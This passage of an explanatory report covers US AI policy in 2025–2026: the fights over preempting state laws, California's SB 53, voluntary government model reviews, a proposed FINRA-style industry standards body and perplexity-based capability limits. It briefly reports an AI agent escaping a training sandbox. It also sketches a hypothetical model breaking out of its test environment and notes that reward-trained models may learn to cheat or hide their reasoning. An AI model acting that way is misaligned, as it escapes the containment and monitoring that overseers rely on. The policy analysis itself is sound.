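
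### What OpenAI wanted from Washington

Altman opposed separate state laws just as firmly. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked how a patchwork of them would affect American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad", and that he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with "50 different sets of regulation". He wanted one federal framework with a "light touch".

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. Congress can decide how much state law to override. Suppose it requires Heron's developer to test the model before release. California could add a yearly audit if Congress made the federal rule a floor, but not if Congress made it a ceiling. Congress could also forbid state rules without passing any of its own, which would leave Heron's developer with no such rules to follow at either level.

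OpenAI had made its own proposal two months before the hearing. On 13 March, Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, responded to the White House's request for suggestions for its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" through a single office in the Commerce Department, possibly a "reimagined" version of the AI Safety Institute. The office would help develop standards for evaluating frontier models, share classified intelligence about threats, and give companies an easier path to government contracts.

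In return, participating companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". The submission gave SB 1047 as its example, although Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier. A company could therefore have escaped a state's mandatory safety rules by joining a federal programme that had none. The submission didn't say what would happen if the government's tests showed that a model was dangerous.

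Lehane wrote that states had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. Most state bills never become law, and many of these concerned deepfakes or government purchasing and wouldn't have affected the training of a frontier model. The Bloomberg Government commentary *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) said that preemption could eliminate all the bills instantly. OpenAI's detailed request was narrower, though in its opening paragraph OpenAI did ask for relief from all of them.

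Lehane also argued that state laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is partly true. California would struggle to fine a Chinese developer that had no American office and posted its model online. But the federal government would have the same trouble, so this is an argument against regulating American companies at all, rather than for one federal law over several state ones.

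### Ninety-nine votes to one

At the end of the May hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" during which states would not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach "sounds great to me".

Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI, including laws already in force. States could still have applied general laws, such as those against fraud. Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* that the moratorium would have blocked many rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes.

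The bill was going through a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a measure by simple majority, but only if it affects the budget. Republicans on the Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for internet infrastructure, so that a state enforcing its AI laws could lose funds. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and that White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

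Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties and included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on state child safety and privacy laws, and agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that would exempt some of them. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Cantwell said the compromise did nothing for children or consumers and called it "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

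The deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and early on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with even Cruz voting to remove it. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about a national AI law, since many would have accepted preemption if it came with federal protections. Cantwell herself said that removing the moratorium would let senators work on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

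### One rule or fifty

Supporters of a single national rule usually argue first that companies would need a lot of lawyers to comply with fifty laws with different definitions and deadlines, and that small companies can least afford them. Intrator applied the argument to data centers, telling the Senate that a company might spend an enormous sum on one and then find it "trapped in a jurisdiction" whose rules prevented its full use.

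This argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, because those laws mostly exempt small companies and states can copy each other. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a frontier AI law after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. A developer that had already written a safety framework for California could reuse most of it in New York.

A better argument against separate state laws is that they affect people who had no vote on them. Developers don't train a separate frontier model for each state, so if California makes a developer change a model, people in Ohio get the changed model too. Congress represents both states, and it can also draw on the national security expertise that OpenAI had cited when it opposed SB 1047.

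But these are arguments for passing a federal law, and the moratorium contained none of the protections such a law might have. Republican opponents said it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The moratorium could also have made a federal law less likely, because companies that face a dozen state laws have a strong reason to support a national one, and would lose it if Congress abolished the state laws first.

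Cruz told the hearing that Congress had protected the early internet with a ten-year moratorium in 1998. This precedent gives his argument little support, because the moratorium covered only certain taxes, and states could still police fraud and protect consumers online. It was also originally due to last three years, not ten. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

Brad Smith compared AI regulation to privacy law. Congress never passed a general privacy law, but Europe did, and most large American companies now follow Europe's rules at home because one system is simpler. If Congress blocks state AI laws and passes none of its own, American companies may again follow rules that Americans had no part in writing.

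### California tries again

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended protecting whistleblowers and making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Scott Wiener based his new bill, SB 53, largely on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
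|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No general ban on release |
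| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required, but developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Suppose an AI company has promised in its published framework not to release a model that can guide a biology student through making a pathogen. Its tests show that a new model can do this, but the company releases it anyway. Under SB 53 the attorney general can sue, because the company broke its own rule. If the company had promised only to "consider" the risk, the release might be legal. The company can also loosen its framework, as OpenAI did in April 2025, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

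SB 53 therefore makes self-policing enforceable while letting companies decide most of what they promise. This improves on the voluntary commitments because a false statement about safety can now lead to a fine. But the fines are small. Heron's developer would risk $1 million for a first violation, compared with about $17 million under SB 1047.

OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor formally opposed it. In an August letter to Newsom that did not name SB 53, Lehane suggested that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a federal testing agreement and had said it would sign the European code, so under its own proposal it would have counted as complying with California's law from the first day. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with Altman's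 testimony at the May hearing, where he used Europe as his example of rules that hold a company back.

There is a decent case for avoiding duplicate paperwork, and the final law lets the state accept equivalent federal incident reports. But the federal agreement was voluntary, so OpenAI was asking California to accept a promise in place of a legal duty. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the parts that allowed coordination with the federal government.

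### The subpoenas

OpenAI's relations with the bill's supporters were worse. Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring its for-profit business, and in 2025 the company's lawyers sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony that a party to a lawsuit can send to outsiders who may have relevant evidence.

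One subpoena went to Encode, a small group that had sponsored SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting Musk's effort to block the restructuring. On 10 October its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena asked for his communications about SB 53 and any links to Musk. Calvin said Musk didn't fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another watchdog group, said OpenAI had demanded his communications about its restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

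Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to enter the case, and that the company wanted to know who was funding groups that backed Musk. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Asking about Musk's money was reasonable. Demanding a group's conversations about SB 53, a state safety bill, is much harder to defend, because they have little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

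Whatever OpenAI intended, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford such a dispute, unlike a group with a handful of employees. Outside watchdogs had become more important since 2024, when OpenAI's exit agreements were discouraging former employees from speaking.

### Brockman's money and Sacks's accusation

In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife, Anna, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its other main backer was Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. The network centers on a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

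Leading the Future wanted a national AI framework and opposed a patchwork of state laws. In November it named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the state's frontier AI bill and was running for Congress. Other state legislators could take this as a warning that they might lose a seat if they wrote such a bill. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

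The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as individuals. OpenAI did not fund the group, and Altman was not among its announced backers, so its campaigns aren't evidence of what the company or Altman would have done. But the group opposed the same state laws that OpenAI wanted Congress to override, and voters could hardly be expected to ignore that one of its largest donors worked at OpenAI.

Andreessen had argued in 2023 that leading AI companies would use safety rules to form a cartel. In 2025, his firm and OpenAI's president were funding the same campaign against state rules. Sacks was still making the capture argument, but against Anthropic instead of OpenAI. On 14 October he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation. He was responding to an essay by the Anthropic co-founder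 Jack Clark about Clark's fear of the technology.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which largely refutes the claim that the law would crush startups. Sacks's point about influence was stronger, since Anthropic did lobby for a law that resembled its existing practices. But lobbying to remove rules can benefit a company just as much, and Sacks did not call that "capture".

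### Persuasion and the insurer of last resort

Three days after Sacks's post, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman before an audience in California. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman says he worries more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. If most of the world talks to the same few models, those models could shift what people believe without anyone planning it.

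This was close to the "subtle societal misalignments" he had described in Dubai, and he still had no rule to propose for it. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework six months earlier. After the May hearing, Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, had asked Altman in writing whether the government should ban superhuman persuasion by AI. In his answer, which the Senate Commerce Committee printed, Altman said that OpenAI's systems have "robust guardrails" but didn't address a ban.

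Cowen also asked about insurance against disaster. Nuclear power offers a model, since American law limits what a plant's owner must pay after an accident. Altman expected that for AI too "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", though he didn't expect it to issue insurance policies. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. In November he said he had meant a catastrophe that only a government could deal with, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack.

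He is probably right that the public would pay for much of the damage. But the owner of a nuclear plant, who gets limited liability, must also hold a strict licence and accept resident federal inspectors. In 2025 OpenAI asked for liability protection while Altman rejected approval before release, which strengthened Gary Marcus's earlier complaint about who pays for harm from AI products.

### The December order

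Supporters of preemption tried again in Congress in the autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and assigns tasks to federal agencies.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with laws on the list would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies would consider whether they could withhold grants from states that refused to stop enforcing such laws.

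The order also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It directed the Federal Trade Commission's chairman to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a law for Congress. Their draft could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The order did not list frontier safety among these exceptions.

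An executive order can't repeal a state law, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The administration would have to persuade judges instead. One of its suggested arguments is that state AI laws unlawfully regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. That argument looks difficult to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from farms in other states.

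The free-speech argument may be stronger against a law like SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. The state could reply that a safety framework, much like a warning label, contains facts about a dangerous product. The order itself did not suspend any state laws, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

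## 2026: government reviews, an industry standards body and limits on AI

In April 2026, four months after President Trump's order against state AI laws, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. This gave the Trump administration a reason to want some control over AI itself. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

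On 26 April, two months before the government delayed one of OpenAI's products, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that society should settle the key decisions about AI through democratic processes and not leave them to AI labs alone. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

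### Thirty days' access

The June order has two voluntary parts, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. One is a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure cooperate to find and fix software flaws. The other is a framework for sharing frontier models with the government, which may include giving officials access for up to 30 days before release. According to one of its clauses, the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

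The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists some of what outsiders therefore don't know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a participating company may also share its model with other governments.

Suppose Heron's developer takes part and gives officials access on 1 March. The officials have until the end of the month to run their tests. They might then ask the company to sell Heron only to selected customers. The public doesn't know what the tests are, what result would prompt such a request, or what would happen if the company refused.

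On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Such controls restrict what a company may send abroad, but Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public altogether until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote on X that this was "bad news", explaining that OpenAI had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it didn't think such reviews should become "the long-term default". The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on about 8 July.

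### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing, meaning it works like licensing although no law requires a licence. He makes his fullest case in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

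*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. Published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, it called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

They are mostly right. A licensing agency can refuse a permit, attach conditions to it or revoke it. In June the administration took two models away from the public and attached a condition to a third. But this involved only three models from two companies, and OpenAI agreed to the condition, so nobody knows whether the government could have imposed it. Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block one. The export-control statute does give the Commerce Department real power, but a company might persuade a judge that Congress didn't intend that power to be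 used to decide which products Americans can use.

The arrangement also lacks the parts of licensing that protect the applicant. Under a licensing law, a company normally knows what standard it has to meet and can appeal to a court. Altman's 2023 plan included specific tests that a model would have to pass and independent experts to check the results. In 2026 the administration made a request to OpenAI but wouldn't publish its rules.

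Conner worries that a president could use this power to favor friends. In his hypothetical examples, the administration holds back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested, or gives the Republican Party early access to a model but not the Democrats. He doesn't object to the power itself, and thinks Congress may need to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model for a limited time, provided that it discloses the decision and the company can go to court.

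### "But we of course did it"

OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the day after Trump signed the order. The blueprint proposed a national framework based on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and preparing the rest of the government for risks to national security and public safety.

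CAISI would assess the most capable models before release but have no authority to approve or block them, according to an account of the plan on longform.social. This is a real change from March 2025, when OpenAI wanted companies to work with the government on a "purely voluntary" basis, but it falls well short of the agency Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. If CAISI found that Heron could help a student make a pathogen, it could say so, but it would need some other authority to keep Heron off the market.

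The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted that OpenAI's plan was most specific about preempting state laws. It was much vaguer about how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing, although everything else in the plan depended on these. If Congress acted on the most detailed parts first, it could abolish state rules before federal ones existed.

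By September Altman was more positive about government reviews. At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, he told Axios that officials had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework.

Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* quotes Altman calling the review a "productive process". He noted that it was voluntary but said "we of course did it." He thought working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models improved. After what had happened to Anthropic, a company might say "of course" because it believed in the reviews or because it didn't dare refuse. Altman had asked for government testing since 2023, so he may well have believed in them.

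He also told Axios that when he first testified, in 2023, he thought "that Congress was going to do something". He suggested that it hadn't because people found it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation, and because "it appears to be very hard to get Congress to do big things".

That account of Congress is reasonable, but it leaves out his own part. In 2025 he had told senators that approval before release would be "disastrous" and that industry should work out standards before government adopted them. Congress did more or less what he had advised.

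### Slowing down without Congress

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Chris Lehane, by then its chief global affairs officer, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and he wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. The requirements would apply to a handful of rich laboratories and depend on what their models could do. Lehane complained that these laboratories "largely set their own rules", as critics of self-policing had been saying since 2024.

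He had also changed his mind about the states. In 2025 he had asked for relief from their AI bills, but he now wanted them to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. If enough states passed similar laws, he argued, Congress could eventually adopt the result as the national standard. He called this "reverse federalism". OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature:

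- SB 813 would set up a way to designate independent organizations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence.
- SB 1119 would protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards.

Lehane admitted that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of these earlier and had reconsidered because models had recently become much more capable. He was less candid about SB 53, California's 2025 frontier law. He listed it among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but the company had neither endorsed nor opposed it at the time. None of the four new bills, as he described them, would stop a developer from releasing a model like Heron.

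Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. He asked the US government for an antitrust waiver, because companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law. Altman backed him the same day and said on 14 September what OpenAI would do.

Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. But according to *Sam Altman*, a report in The Next Web by Constantin (2026), OpenAI didn't need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Altman wrote that company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had focused on the release of finished models. OpenAI now also wrote "explicit safety cases" before any training run it expected to make a model significantly more capable.

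A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long written them. Before training Heron, a developer might argue that the model is unlikely to learn to break out of its test environment, that monitors would detect any attempt, and that the environment would contain the model even if it tried. The developer would then have to support each claim with evidence, such as tests on smaller models.

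This is a good idea, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI had already partly promised it, since the 2023 framework required tests before, during and after training. The value of a safety case also depends on who can reject it. In Britain, an offshore operator must submit its case to a government regulator and can't run the installation until the regulator accepts it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own leadership makes the final decision.

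There is some evidence that OpenAI meant what it said. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the isolated set of computers meant to contain it. Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that the company will stop after an incident has happened, but it would be harder to stop for a danger that its own researchers still disagree about.

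### How FINRA works

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In a proposal published on X on 14 July, he argued that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that the world wasn't ready for it.

Hassabis wanted the United States to create an organization that would test the most powerful AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would pay for most of it, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the organization could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

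FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision, in this case by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private nonprofit, funded by its members' fees, that writes rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes.

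With few exceptions, federal law requires a firm to join FINRA before it deals in securities with the public. An applicant has to show that it has enough money, proper supervision and qualified staff, and its brokers have to pass exams. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which employ over 600,000 registered brokers.

FINRA usually drafts its rules and files them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether they are consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself and, in extreme cases, remove FINRA's officers or cancel its registration.

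FINRA enforces the rules by inspecting firms and demanding records and testimony. If its staff accuse a broker of misleading customers and the broker doesn't settle, a panel hears the case and can impose a fine, a suspension or a permanent ban. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to then, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers over system failures and misleading information.

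FINRA also failed to discover Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, which came to light only in 2008, even though its inspectors and those of its predecessor had visited his brokerage for years. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate. The SEC had that authority and missed the fraud too. An AI body that tested only finished models would similarly miss what a company did with a model before asking to release it.

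### A standards body without a statute

FINRA gets most of its power from Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could set up their body by contract, but it would then have only the powers its members gave it.

| Power | FINRA | An AI body without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law makes nearly all brokers join | A company can stay out, or leave |
| Rules | The SEC approves most of them after public comment | Members approve them |
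| Information | A firm that refuses to hand over records can lose its right to do business | Members hand over what the contract requires |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Fines that members agreed to in advance |
| Expulsion | Usually ends a firm's business with the public | Embarrasses the company |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | To an arbitrator or a court, under contract law |

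Expulsion is the most important item. If waiting three months would cost Heron's developer $2 billion, and the body threatened to fine it $500 million for refusing to wait, the company would do better to pay the fine, or to resign first and pay nothing. A broker can't make the same choice, because it can't trade with the public without belonging to FINRA. Members could make leaving more expensive by putting a large sum into a shared account and forfeiting it if they left, though American courts may refuse to enforce a contractual fine far above the likely damage.

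An AI body might also find other ways to attract members. Insurers could charge non-members more, and government departments could refuse to buy non-members' models. But Chinese developers would have little reason to join, and neither would a company that publishes its models' weights and sells nothing to the government.

Even an industry body with statutory authority would need close supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC could review the decision, because a private organization shouldn't exercise that much public power alone. Congress would therefore need a government agency with enough experts to overrule the AI companies, rather than leaving the job to them. The SEC had existed for more than 70 years when FINRA took its present form.

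Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, rejected the idea of a standards body before the three companies announced it. He had warned in Davos in 2024 that AI rules might hurt small companies, and on 13 September he accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that everyone agreed AI needed guardrails, but that there was no agreement on who should write them, who should have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him.

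Gomez competes with these companies, but his objection is serious. A cartel raises prices by limiting what its members sell. If the three leading labs agreed to delay their best models, outsiders couldn't tell whether they did it for safety or for money. The labs would also design the tests and pay the staff who decided whether a smaller rival had passed. Altman himself had told the podcaster David Senra in August that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

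FINRA's bylaws partly address this problem by requiring its board to have more members from outside the securities industry than from within it. An AI body could adopt the same rule. It could also publish its tests and apply them only to models above a high threshold, which would exempt a company of Cohere's size for some time. The best protection is a government agency that can reject the body's rules, but Congress would have to give an agency that power.

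Lehane had written that industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory rules, but also that OpenAI would build the standards "with or without government support". The second promise is much easier to keep than the first. Stigler's theory of capture concerned industries that used the state's power to keep out rivals. A standards body without a statute has less of that power, so it is less able to shut out a rival such as Cohere or to stop OpenAI.

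Altman made a similar case to the UN Security Council in September, when he said that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. On 21 September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements, and shared procedures for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. These standards are more modest than the agency with inspectors that he had proposed since 2023. They may also be more acceptable to the US government, which had rejected global governance of AI that February.

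### Three dismissals

Any such body would need people inside the companies to tell it the truth. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". In the Associated Press's account of the dispute, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

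The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing what an outside evaluator needs. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and it hasn't published the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether this was a serious breach. But the company decided what METR could access, wrote the confidentiality rules and ran the investigation, so an evaluator in METR's position can't easily find out whether it is being told everything.

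The dispute also exposes a gap in the law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give the same protection to someone who tells a private evaluator. Amodei has suggested putting outside evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would then depend less on what researchers are willing to tell them.

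### Limits that move

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published their most ambitious proposal of the year, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They believe AI should "maximize human empowerment", which they give as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of humanity's future to it, and they wanted every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

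They proposed two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

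The proposal resembles the yearly limit on capability that Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in 2023. That plan didn't explain how to measure capability, but the new one has a suggested measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a document and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on that token is

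loss = −ln(probability it gave to the token that came next)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model hasn't seen, and then calculate

perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives a better, lower perplexity of 6.7. A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

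In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's own figures for log-perplexity, which is the same as average loss, although they would help competitors. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of these figures, and the last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

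| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| The level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The figures are low partly because OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. They had also begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the published data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one. The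 new rate is estimated from less than a year of models, so it may not last.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Developers now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expected this method to become less reliable, and gave a replacement for it as an example of a milestone. So the rule for Heron might be that nobody trains a model below 0.70 until such a replacement works.

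### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the data on 4 December and published Anthropic's own curve, but he saw three problems with a limit based on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out these problems with Anthropic's figures.

First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much better (lower) loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

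Second, a developer can change the loss figure by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. Third, a limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results may learn to cheat or to hide what it is doing, so the limit might encourage the kind of training that makes models hardest to monitor.

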